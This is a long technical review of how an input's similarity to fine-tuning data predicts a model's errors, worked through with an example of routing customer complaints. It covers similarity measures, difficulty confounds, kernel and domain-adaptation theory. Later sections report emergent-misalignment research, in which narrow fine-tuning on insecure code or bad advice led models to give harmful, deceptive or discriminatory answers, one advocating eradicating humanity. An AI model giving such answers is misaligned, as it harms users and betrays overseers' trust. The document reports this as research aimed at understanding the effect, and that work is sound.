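Five models give only ten pairs, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The pairs are also not independent, since each model appears in four of them. Ren and colleagues call the analysis suggestive and point out an exception. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, sentences from GPT 5.5 overlapped with those from Gemini 3 and Llama, yet detectors trained on GPT 5.5's text did poorly on other models' text, and detectors trained on other models' text did poorly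 on GPT 5.5's.

The relation may be stronger here because the models rewrote the same abstracts, which removed most differences in subject. The remaining differences were largely in each model's style, which a detector has to recognise. The seller's complaints also differ in subject, so a general similarity score may predict the routing model's errors less accurately.

### When similarity measures disagree

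Similarity scores also depend on the choice of measure, and different measures can disagree. Yauney and colleagues compared several across the BIG-bench Lite tasks and found no significant correlation between different kinds of measure. MAUVE and the nearest-neighbour cosine are both meant to be higher for more similar data, but their correlation was −0.48 for one pretraining collection and −0.38 for the other. These figures make it unlikely that the two measures are interchangeable, though there are too few tasks to establish that they are negatively correlated.

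Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, found that similarity measures can agree in a controlled comparison but disagree on real data. They used the measures to predict how much a model gains from seeing specialised data during pretraining, rather than only during fine-tuning. This gain is different from the model's errors on unfamiliar items, but the similarity measures are much the same. For the controlled comparison, they varied the amount of Japanese in the pretraining data of a model that would learn to translate from English to Japanese. All five measures predicted the gain well, with correlations stronger than 0.85 in the expected direction.

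The agreement disappeared when Baek and colleagues compared general web text with collections on chemistry, music and mathematics. One measure was the AUC of a classifier that used general embeddings to tell the specialised text from the web text. A higher AUC means the two are easier to separate, and so less similar. The AUC's correlation with the gain was +0.90 in the Japanese comparison but −0.98 across the three subjects. By this measure, music notation was the closest to web text, although the model gained most from seeing music early. They suspect the embeddings picked up superficial features, such as ordinary keyboard characters arranged in patterns.

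A correlation of −0.98 across only three subjects is weak evidence that the measure is reliably misleading. The classifier also separated all three collections from web text almost perfectly (its lowest AUC was 0.988, for music), so its scores could barely show which collection was farthest away.

Which training examples are nearest to an item can also depend on the similarity measure. *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* (2024) compared word matching with embeddings in a collection of research papers on visualisation. On average, fewer than five of a paper's ten nearest neighbours by words were among its hundred nearest by embeddings. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) compared embedding models and found little overlap between the ten passages that different models retrieved for the same query, even when the models' embeddings were similar by an overall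 measure. Overlap was higher within a few model families.

A more advanced embedding model doesn't necessarily give better similarity scores. *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that averaging a small language model's initial token embeddings worked about as well as some methods that need much more compute. It concludes that embeddings made for search may not be suited to comparing training examples.

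The seller can test each candidate measure by calculating its AUC for predicting the routing model's errors on the 2,000 labelled test complaints. If the model made 200 errors, a useless measure's AUC could differ from 0.5 by about 0.04 through chance. An AUC of 0.56 would therefore be barely distinguishable from chance, and the test set would be too small to show that a measure with that score was better than one with 0.54.

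## Are dissimilar inputs harder because they are dissimilar?

Suppose again that the routing model correctly routes 92% of the half of the test complaints most like its training data, and 88% of the other half. The less similar half may be harder because it contains more complaints that nobody could route with confidence, rather than because the training data contained too few complaints like them. If so, paying clerks to label more unusual complaints won't help the seller much.

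In *'Hardness' of Samples Need to be Quantified for a Reliable Evaluation System*, Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues (2022) come close to treating dissimilarity and difficulty as the same thing. They score each test item's hardness by how little it resembles the training data, without using its label. To check the score, they trained ten models on IMDb film reviews, then tested them on other IMDb reviews and on SST-2. BERT and models like it made fewer errors on items that were closer to the training data. This is only a correlation, and in some cases errors did not rise steadily as similarity fell.

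### What else differs in a low-similarity split

Any property that makes complaints harder to route, and is more common among the dissimilar ones, can produce an accuracy gap even if dissimilarity itself has no effect. Length is an example. Suppose the model correctly routes 96% of detailed complaints but only 76% of very short ones, such as "Broken. Want refund", and that neither rate depends on similarity to the training data. If very short complaints make up 20% of the more similar half and 40% of the less similar half, accuracy will be 92% on the more similar half and 88% on the other.

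Some embedding models tend to give short texts lower similarity scores. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* cut 20,000 Reddit comments to the same length and measured the average cosine between them. With the embedding model BGE, the average rose from 0.452 at ten words to 0.612 at 150 words, while with mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. The remedy is to compare texts only with others of similar length. The paper used five length groups, with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words.

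Rare words can have a similar effect. A complaint full of engineers' jargon differs from the seller's 8,000 training examples, but the model may misroute the complaint because it learned little about those words in pretraining, rather than because of that difference.

Unusual complaints may also have less reliable labels. A complaint that mentions a late parcel, a double charge and a cracked lid could go to any of three departments. If the recorded department is wrong for 2% of the more similar half and 6% of the less similar half, a model that always chose the right department would score 98% on the first half and 94% on the second. Godbole and Jia's rare-looking SNLI items probably had unreliable labels, but so did many of the close neighbours with different labels that Kambhatla and colleagues checked.

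Finally, an unusual situation may take more steps to work out. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it will solve 97% of complaints that take one step and 89% of those that take four.

These differences can hide an effect of dissimilarity as well as imitate one. In Tan and colleagues' study of personalised models, the larger base model did better on the outlier users than on the average user, which could have hidden any drop in performance caused by the outliers' dissimilarity to the training users.

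### Comparing with the base model

The base model has never seen the seller's complaints, so similarity to them can't have helped it. If it also does worse on the less similar half, something else makes that half harder. The seller can describe the four departments to the base model, have it route the same test complaints, and calculate

difference in gains = (F_similar − B_similar) − (F_dissimilar − B_dissimilar)

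where F is the accuracy of the fine-tuned model and B that of the base model. Here are two possible outcomes:

| | More similar half | Less similar half |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 92% | 88% |
| Base model, first outcome | 70% | 66% |
| Base model, second outcome | 70% | 70% |

In the first outcome, fine-tuning added 22 points to both halves, so the 4-point gap existed before fine-tuning. In the second, it added 22 points to one half and 18 to the other. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the gains from reinforcement learning shrank as problems became more distant, so a fixed difference in difficulty between near and distant problems can't fully explain their results.

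The result can depend on how the seller measures improvement. In the first outcome, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 22 points on both halves, but it removed 73% of the base model's errors on the more similar half (22 out of 30 points) and only 65% on the other (22 out of 34). The check also fails if the base model can't do the task at all, because a model that guesses will score about 25% on both halves even if one is much harder.

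Another problem is that fine-tuning might help less with hard complaints than with easy ones, regardless of their similarity to the training data. If the less similar half contained more hard complaints, its gain would be smaller for that reason alone.

### Difficulty as a separate axis

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested how well the gains from fine-tuning carry over between easy and hard questions. They estimated difficulty from the answers that thousands of language models had already given on a public leaderboard, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six datasets. Their method comes from educational testing. It assumes that the probability of model j answering question i correctly is

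P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

where θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers. As a check, Kordi and colleagues tested models from the Qwen3 family, which had played no part in the estimates, and their accuracy also fell as the estimated difficulty rose.

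They then sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every group with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They measured each result as the change from the model's score on the same group before fine-tuning, which accounts for how well the base model already did.

Fine-tuning usually helped most on groups close in difficulty to the training group. The gains shrank as the gap widened, and sometimes the model did worse than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, which has exam questions from many subjects, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on the next easiest groups, but its performance fell quickly on the harder half. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at the easy ones. ARC and GSM8K were exceptions. Fine-tuning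 changed almost nothing on ARC's science questions. On GSM8K's school maths problems, the Qwen2.5 models improved moderately across difficulty levels, but the Llama models mostly did not.

*Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning on fairly easy examples improved results on easy test items and worsened them on harder ones. Very difficult training examples lowered results on test items of every difficulty, but with more training data they began to help on the harder items.

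Low-similarity complaints may therefore gain less from fine-tuning because their difficulty doesn't match that of the training data. But Kordi and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because they grouped questions by difficulty alone. The easy and hard groups may also differ in subject, particularly in a mixed collection like BBH.

To separate the effect of dissimilarity from that of difficulty, the seller can compare similar and dissimilar complaints that are equally difficult. The measure of difficulty must not come from the fine-tuned model. Answer length and the number of reasoning steps don't reliably track difficulty for language models. Kordi and colleagues found that the number of steps had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. For answer length, the correlation was 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro.

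The seller could instead have several general-purpose models route the 2,000 test complaints, and call a complaint hard if most of them get it wrong. The results might look like this:

| | More similar half | Less similar half |
|---|---|---|
| Easy complaints | 800, of which 95% right | 600, of which 94% right |
| Hard complaints | 200, of which 80% right | 400, of which 79% right |
| All complaints | 1,000, of which 92% right | 1,000, of which 88% right |

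Among complaints of equal difficulty, the gap is only 1 point, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. The other 3 points arise because the less similar half has more hard complaints. But matching on difficulty can also remove part of the effect of dissimilarity. If unusual complaints are also rare on the web, the general-purpose models may do poorly on them because they are unfamiliar.

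Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a related method for data from a new source. They compare the old and new sources on the kinds of item that both contain, and so divide the rise in errors into three parts. Suppose the seller's model has these error rates:

| Complaints | Error rate | Rise from the row above | Explanation of the rise |
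|---|---|---|---|
| All of the seller's | 8% | | |
| The seller's, of kinds both companies receive | 11% | 3 points | familiar but harder kinds |
| The rival's, of those same kinds | 12% | 1 point | a changed labelling rule |
| All of the rival's | 15% | 3 points | kinds the seller rarely or never receives |

Cai and colleagues find the shared kinds by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart and giving the most weight to items it can't place confidently. They applied the method to satellite images and census data. One census model predicted employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accuracy in Maryland. The last part of the rise still doesn't separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, because the kinds that only the rival receives might be hard for a model trained on any data.

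### Adding similar examples

All of these checks compare different test items. A stronger test keeps the items fixed and retrains the model on different data. Any change in accuracy then can't be explained by a complaint's length, wording, label or number of steps.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines the effect of a training example x on the model's performance on x itself in this way:

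effect of x = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

Each model was trained either with x or without it, so it can provide only one of the two values in the subtraction. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) calls these values potential outcomes, a term from the study of cause and effect. To avoid retraining for every example, the 2021 paper trains models on random subsets of the data and uses the same models to estimate the effect of each example.

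Kirchenbauer and colleagues applied this logic to similar examples as well as identical ones. They chose 1,000 of the 14,042 test questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase each question and its answer options three times. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for two passes over about 100,000 training questions plus up to three paraphrases of each chosen test question, with or without an exact copy.

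An exact copy multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.9, enough to raise a 60% chance of answering correctly to about 74%. The regression coefficients imply that three paraphrases together multiplied the odds by about 1.8. Density, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated without using the model's answers, also predicted accuracy. Questions with more planted copies or paraphrases had higher density, and the model got more of them right.

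This is good evidence that very similar training examples can improve performance. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary similarity, because each copy or paraphrase came with the correct answer, which the model could remember. Spiesberger and colleagues found that fine-tuning on semantic duplicates raised scores, but fine-tuning on items that only had similar embeddings did not. Even exact copies had a limited effect in two passes. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained a model on only the test questions, it took around 30 passes to approach a perfect score.

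Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tried the reverse, making test questions less similar to the training data. They sorted the training questions into broad subject groups, removed one group of 2,000 to 4,000 questions at a time, and retrained the model. Density fell for test questions on the missing subjects, as expected, but the changes in accuracy were small and inconsistent. Oddly, removing the maths questions had an unusually large effect on biology. They call the experiment inconclusive. Each group made up at most about 4% of the training questions, and Llama 2 had probably learned much of the same material in pretraining.

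For pretraining data, they measured only correlations, and the direction depended on how they estimated density. They took 10,000 random segments of Pythia 6.9B's pretraining data and measured the model's perplexity on each. When they calculated density from a segment's 1,000 nearest neighbours, perplexity was lower where density was higher, though the effect was small. When they calculated it from a random sample of other segments, perplexity was slightly higher where density was higher. They suggest that a text that is fairly close to many random texts may have no especially close neighbours.

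These comparisons covered only segments of 250 to 350 characters, so length is unlikely to explain the results. Other factors could explain them, such as standard phrases, which are both common in the corpus and easy to predict.

### Removing similar examples

A larger removal experiment used CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions and can sort pictures into categories by choosing the caption that fits best. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) changed CLIP's pretraining data rather than fine-tuning the model, so their numbers don't apply to the seller's model. Their design is still instructive because they first measured a correlation between similarity and accuracy, then tested whether similarity was the cause.

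CLIP's accuracy correlated strongly with how similar the test image was to the nearest training image. On a test set of sketches, CLIP was right 35% of the time when the nearest training image had a cosine similarity of 0.38, and 69% of the time when the training data contained a duplicate.

To test whether dissimilarity itself makes inputs harder, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images similar to the test sketches from CLIP's training data. They set the cutoff using ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled pictures, mostly photographs. For each sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet picture, then removed every training image that was more similar to the sketch than that picture was. This took out 8.3 million of 201 million images.

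When CLIP was retrained from scratch without the images most similar to the test sketches, its accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, and equally good at recognising ordinary ImageNet pictures, would score an estimated 14% or so. The most similar images therefore explained about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage. On four of the other five test sets, removing the most similar images changed accuracy by less than 1% of its original value.

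Many less similar sketches were still in the training data, however. In a follow-up, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that a version of the training data pruned for all six test sets still contained at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions. They built a new training set of 57 million images from which a classifier had filtered out nearly all renditions, and compared it with a random 57 million images from the same web collection. These are the average accuracies, on test sets from which they had removed pictures of the wrong kind:

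| Training data | Photographs and other natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on renditions more than halved when the training data contained almost no renditions, although the model was slightly better at natural images. Being unlike the training data can therefore make inputs much harder, but here it mattered much more that the training data included that general kind of picture than that it included a close match for each test picture. A nearest-neighbour score doesn't distinguish between lacking a close match and lacking that whole kind of input. For the seller, deleting the few training complaints closest to a test complaint about a leaking kettle might do little harm if hundreds of other complaints about leaks remained.

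*To See is Not to Master* found a similar result when fine-tuning language models to write code, where removing the closest examples did no more harm than removing random ones. But Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that the right examples can matter a great deal. They trained small language models from scratch on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, then tested them on 15 points of grammar, using pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. For each point, they estimated how much every training sentence had contributed to the model's preference for the grammatical versions. They set aside direct examples of the construction, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences and trained the model again.

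For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences matched to the influential ones on length and word frequency, to rule out those two explanations. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 points of grammar, by a median of about 12 percentage points and by as much as 44. It also lowered accuracy more than removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs.

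The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test pairs than the matched random sentences did, but they shared part of the grammatical structure at a median of 4.7 times the rate. One test pair contrasts "themselves" with "itself" as the pronoun for patients who "didn't investigate". An influential training sentence for this point of grammar was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", in which the pronoun also has to agree with a plural subject. A similarity score based mainly on subject matter would probably be low for these two sentences.

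## How far does the effect of fine-tuning spread from its examples?

A fine-tuning example can affect a model's output on text about a completely different subject. The grammar experiment showed that a training sentence about ESPN's personalities can help a model choose a pronoun for a group of patients. Yet fine-tuned models also fail on questions that repeat almost every word of their training data. Tracing how a single training example changes the model's other outputs helps explain both results.

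### How one example changes other answers

Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to improve its output on one example or a small batch. Every input passes through the same parameters, so a step taken for one example also changes the outputs for other inputs. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) studied when a simple formula can describe these changes.

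Write f(x) for the score that the seller's model gives to "defects" for complaint x. The gradient ∇f(x) is a list with one number per parameter, which is how fast f(x) rises as that parameter increases. After one step on training complaint xₜ, the score of any complaint x changes by about

change in f(x) ≈ −η · χₜ · K(x, xₜ), where K(x, xₜ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xₜ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. χₜ is the slope of the training loss as f(xₜ) rises. It is negative when the score of xₜ ought to be higher, and it shrinks towards zero as the model gets xₜ right. K, the neural tangent kernel, is large when the two complaints depend on the parameters in the same way. Adding up the steps gives the total effect of fine-tuning:

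f_after(x) − f_before(x) ≈ −η · Σ χₜ · K(x, xₜ), summed over all training steps

Suppose the model has only two parameters, and it scores a complaint by multiplying the number of appliance words by one parameter and the number of money words by the other, then adding the results. The gradient for each complaint is then its pair of word counts: (9, 1) for the toaster complaint, (8, 2) for its rewording and (1, 9) for the bank complaint. K is 82 between the toaster complaint and itself, 74 between it and the rewording, and 18 between it and the bank complaint. If η · χₜ is −0.01, one step on the toaster complaint raises the three scores by 0.82, 0.74 and 0.18.

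Unlike cosine similarity, K depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them, so some inputs change more than others at the same angle. The effects of the training examples also add up, so an input far from all of them can still change a great deal if they push its score in the same direction. For example, if each of the seller's 8,000 training complaints moved a distant input's score by only 0.001, the score wouldn't change if half pushed it up and half pushed it down, but it would rise by 8 if they all pushed it up. That is more than ten times the effect of the toaster complaint on its own rewording, although in practice the pushes shrink as the model learns.

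The formula assumes that each step is small and that the gradients stay roughly the same throughout fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues tested it on RoBERTa-base with 14 tasks and only 16 or 64 training examples per label. They solved each task using only the kernel values from before fine-tuning, and compared the result with real fine-tuning. These are some of the accuracies with 64 examples per label:

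| Task | Real fine-tuning | Kernel only |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| News topics (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel fairly consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. On eight of those, direct measurements also suggested that fine-tuning had worked in the way the formula assumes. Phrasing the task as filling in a blank helped, for example by adding "It was ___" to a review and having the model choose between "great" and "terrible". On tasks where the kernel was only 3 points behind fine-tuning with such a phrase, it was up to 16 points behind without one. The weak result on TREC may have a similar cause, since its added text was just a colon. The formula seems to work best when the model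 can almost do the task already and needs only a slight adjustment.

If the formula holds, the relevant similarity is K, which depends on the model the seller is fine-tuning. A sentence embedding from a different model can only approximate K.

Some evidence comes from *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter models on narrow datasets, such as risky financial advice, and measured how the hidden states of unrelated test prompts shifted. The more a test prompt's hidden state had overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more its shift resembled theirs. In a middle layer, at the prompt's last token, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how well the training shifts could reproduce the test shifts, compared with about 3% for overlap with random directions.

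The figure dropped to 25% when Zhang and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all the prompt's tokens, and to 26% when they used the last layer. So similarities between hidden states can miss most of the pattern, depending on which tokens and layer the states come from. The kernel account is about gradients rather than hidden states, so this result is related to that account but doesn't test it.

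### What theory guarantees on distant data

A much-cited theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, limits the error rate on a new source of data. It covers tasks with two labels, such as "defects" and "not defects", and applies to any rule h that the learner picks from a set of possible rules H. Leaving out a correction for sample size, it is

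ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

- ε_S(h) is the rule's error rate on the source data S, meaning data like the training data, and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the new target data T.
- d(S, T) measures how different the two kinds of data are. Take any two rules in H and compare how often they disagree with each other on S and on T. The divergence d is twice the largest gap that any pair produces, so it lies between 0 and 2.
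- λ is the lowest total error, on S plus T, that any single rule in H can achieve. It is large if the two companies label the same complaints differently.

Suppose the seller's rule is wrong on 8% of the seller's complaints. Some pair of rules disagrees on 10% of those complaints but 50% of the rival's, and no other pair has a larger gap, so d is 0.8. The best single rule is wrong on 2% of the seller's complaints and 3% of the rival's, so λ is 0.05. The seller's rule can then be wrong on at most 8% + 40% + 5% = 53% of the rival's complaints.

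It could also be wrong on 8% of them, or on none. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and d depends on the two rules that diverge most, which may be unrelated to the rule the seller uses. For example, a detector could almost perfectly distinguish the film reviews from the Yelp reviews discussed earlier. If the set of rules includes such a detector, d is close to 2 and the theorem allows an error rate of nearly 100%, but RoBERTa's actual error rate on the Yelp reviews was 5.6%.

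The limit is rarely informative for language models because its correction for sample size can exceed 1, the highest possible error rate. The correction is 4√((2D log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m), where D measures how many different patterns the rules in H can fit, m is the number of unlabelled items from each source, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. With 8,000 complaints from each company, δ at 5% and D at even 1,000, which is tiny for a neural network, the correction is 6.2.

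The theorem is more useful for how it defines distance. A difference between two sources adds to d only if some of the rules the model could learn disagree about it. If all of those rules ignore rhyme, switching from prose to verse adds nothing to d. As in the kernel account, an input's distance from the training data depends on the learner.

### Refusals that fade with distance

In *The Evaluation Game*, Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) measured how far a newly trained behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful prompts, using 47 training prompts repeated until each model had processed 1,600 examples. They then gave each model 2,999 other harmful prompts, ten times each, and had a larger model judge whether each response was a refusal.

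For each test prompt they measured the distance to the nearest training prompt, using embeddings from the model before fine-tuning. Instead of reporting a correlation coefficient, they fitted curves to the refusal rates. The curve in this table is level near the training prompts, slopes, and is level again far away:

| Model | Average refusal before | Average refusal after | Fitted rate near the training prompts | Fitted rate far from them |
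|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% | 80.8% | 100% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1% | 85.6% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.5% | 73.6% | 87% | 26% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the training generalised only locally. That seems right for Llama and Qwen, whose refusal rates on the most distant prompts after training were slightly below their average rates before it. But training must have raised Mistral's refusals even on the most distant prompts, unless it already refused them far more often than other prompts. The curves can't settle this because they show refusal rates after training, not the change from before.

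The high averages would probably have been lower on a random sample of the collection. Wang and colleagues chose 2,116 of the 2,999 test prompts because they were close neighbours of prompts from the densest parts of the collection. The training prompts came from those parts too.

How steeply refusal falls with distance also depends on the embedding used to measure distance. The table uses an embedding that summarises the hidden states of all the model's layers. With an average of the last layer's states instead, Llama's refusal rates were 93% near and 52% far, and the evidence that distance mattered at all for Mistral became weak. On a score of how well a curve would predict new data, Mistral's best curve beat a flat line by 3,667 points with the all-layer embedding but by 6.7 with the last-layer average.

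Training the models to refuse also had little effect on harmless requests. After training on refusals to 47 prompts, they refused most of the harmful test prompts but at most one of 30 ordinary requests.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

The effect of fine-tuning on a new fact can spread much less than this. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), Dai, Rao and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. The models could answer about 4% to 6% of questions about such facts before fine-tuning, and 97% to nearly 100% afterwards.

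The models were then tested on questions that required combining facts from training. For example, one training question covered the fact that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo, and another that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?" Ten of its twelve words appear in the two training questions, ignoring plurals, so it would be close to the training data by most similarity scores. The models answered only 5% to 18% of questions of this kind correctly.

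The models did far better, scoring 77% to 98%, when a question asked what two trained facts had in common. For example, they had learned separately that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that it carries propiolactone, and the test asked which protein carries both. The right answer, ALB, is the one the models already give to each of the training questions. In the chained question, the trained answer for "embryo", IGFBP3, is wrong.

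The models had learned the facts, but apparently stored them in the wrong layers for combining them. Dai, Rao and colleagues took the model's hidden state for the first item in the question and copied it from one layer to another. With the best choice of layers, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on chained biomedical questions from 12% to 50%, compared with 19% when they copied a state belonging to an unrelated fact. They propose that fine-tuning stores a new fact in early or late layers, while the middle layers combine facts. Once the model can recite the fact, the training loss is close to zero, so training does not spread the fact to other layers. This matches the role of χₜ in the kernel formula. The 50% is an upper limit rather than a practical result, because finding the best layers requires knowing the answers. Asking the same model to reason step by step gave 39%.

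The seller could run into the same problem. Suppose the training data teaches the model that the K40 kettle has a faulty thermostat, and separately that complaints about faulty thermostats go to safety. The model may be able to repeat both facts and still send a new K40 complaint to defects.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Some effects of fine-tuning extend to subjects absent from the training data. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure computer code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers have since produced this effect, known as emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning models on bad advice about many subjects.

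*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively, on 168 prompts from outside those subjects. The three kinds of training also had much the same effect. The researchers took 50 pairs of answers, one misaligned and one not, from the medical model's output. Compared with the original model, the finance model had moved towards the misaligned answer in all 50 pairs and the sports model in 49. Because the pairs came from the medical model, they may favour whatever the three models share.

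Domingues and colleagues ran a larger and more controlled comparison, with eight open models, thirteen fine-tuning datasets and 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. For each dataset they left out test items on the same subject. They measured each effect as

shift = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the share of coherent answers that show the behaviour. If that share rises from 20% to 60%, the shift is 0.5.

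The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Llama 3.3 70B at 0.306 and Gemma 4 31B at 0.079. Model size did not explain the differences. Part of Ministral's shift may be a loss of ability, since it also lost 6.7 points on general tests. Qwen3.8's small shift may be due to the training method, which adds small trainable weights to some of a model's components and, in this model, left the attention-like parts of 48 of the 64 layers unchanged. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some differences between models could be luck.

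To check that the bad answers were responsible, Domingues and colleagues trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models barely shifted. Zhang and colleagues got a less clear result when they fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the upvoted ones caused some. Fine-tuning may slightly weaken a model's earlier safety training whatever the data contains.

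The spread is also uneven. Zhang and colleagues found that their models' average harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question. The models' hidden states for the questions before fine-tuning could predict 20% to 50% of this variation. Because the spread is uneven, a small test can miss the effect. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight open-ended questions that researchers commonly use, although their discrimination shift on the larger test was 0.18.

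Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. One theory is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona the model picked up in pretraining. The kernel formula suggests a simpler contributing factor. Every answer in a collection of bad advice is bad, so thousands of small effects on a remote input add up, whereas in the seller's data they largely cancel because different complaints call for different departments. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose that if the training examples are too alike, the model cannot learn where the new behaviour should stop.

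### Conclusions that no single example states

Models can also learn a fact that their fine-tuning examples jointly imply but never state. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this on five tasks. The fine-tuned models could state the implied fact outright and use it in different kinds of task, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did this better than GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning sometimes worked even when putting the same kind of examples in the model's prompt did not.

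Suppose the seller's complaints never say what product Q7 is, but customers mention that it won't boil, that its spout drips and that limescale has ruined it. A model that has learned to predict these complaints might answer "a kettle" when asked what a Q7 is, even though no training example looks like that question. Models can also draw such conclusions about themselves. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that a model fine-tuned to behave in a certain way can describe that behaviour when asked.

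This seems to contradict the failure on chained questions, where the models could not combine even two facts. A likely difference is that every complaint about the Q7 supports the same conclusion, so the model can learn it gradually during training. A chained question requires the model to combine two separate facts while answering, and nothing in the training data rewards it for doing so.

### Which lessons travel

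If that is right, what many examples have in common should spread further than what only one of them teaches. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) offers a rough check, because it tested new questions, new topics and new tasks separately. Jo fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to match how Americans answer multiple-choice questions in opinion surveys. If 54% of respondents chose A, the model should give A a probability of 54%. Jo measured the error as the Wasserstein distance between the model's probabilities and the real shares, so lower is better.

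Fine-tuning reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and to 0.13 on unseen ones, so almost the whole gain carried over. When Jo trained the model on one topic at a time, training on nearly every topic also improved its answers on the others. The largest gains were between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions.

Much of the improvement on unseen questions may come from learning to spread probability across the options. A model could learn this from any survey question and apply it to all of them, without learning much about what Americans think. Without any fine-tuning, Jo made all the model's answers more or less confident by the same factor, and the best setting cut the distance from 0.22 to 0.17, which is more than half of the improvement fine-tuning produced on unseen questions.

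A second dataset, from the game show *Family Feud*, required more specific knowledge. On the show, 100 people answer questions such as what people read besides books. The model had to produce the answers itself, in the same proportions as those people did. Fine-tuning reduced its error by 14 points on the training questions but by only 7 on new ones.

On other tasks the side effects were hard to predict. The survey model became less accurate and less certain on almost all of the exam subjects that Jo plotted. The uncertainty could come from the same tendency to spread probability across answers. But that alone would not change which answer the model ranks first, so the lost accuracy must have another cause. The *Family Feud* model improved on the exam but got worse at conversation. When asked for a joke, it would give the set-up and stop before the punchline, and it cut off about a third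 of its short stories. It had probably learned to stop early from thousands of very short answers.

This pattern is only a tendency, since all 47 refusal prompts trained the same behavior, yet refusal still faded with distance from the training examples in all three models. The studies used different models and measures of spread, and none trained one model on both a shared habit and a set of separate facts and then compared the two at equal distances.

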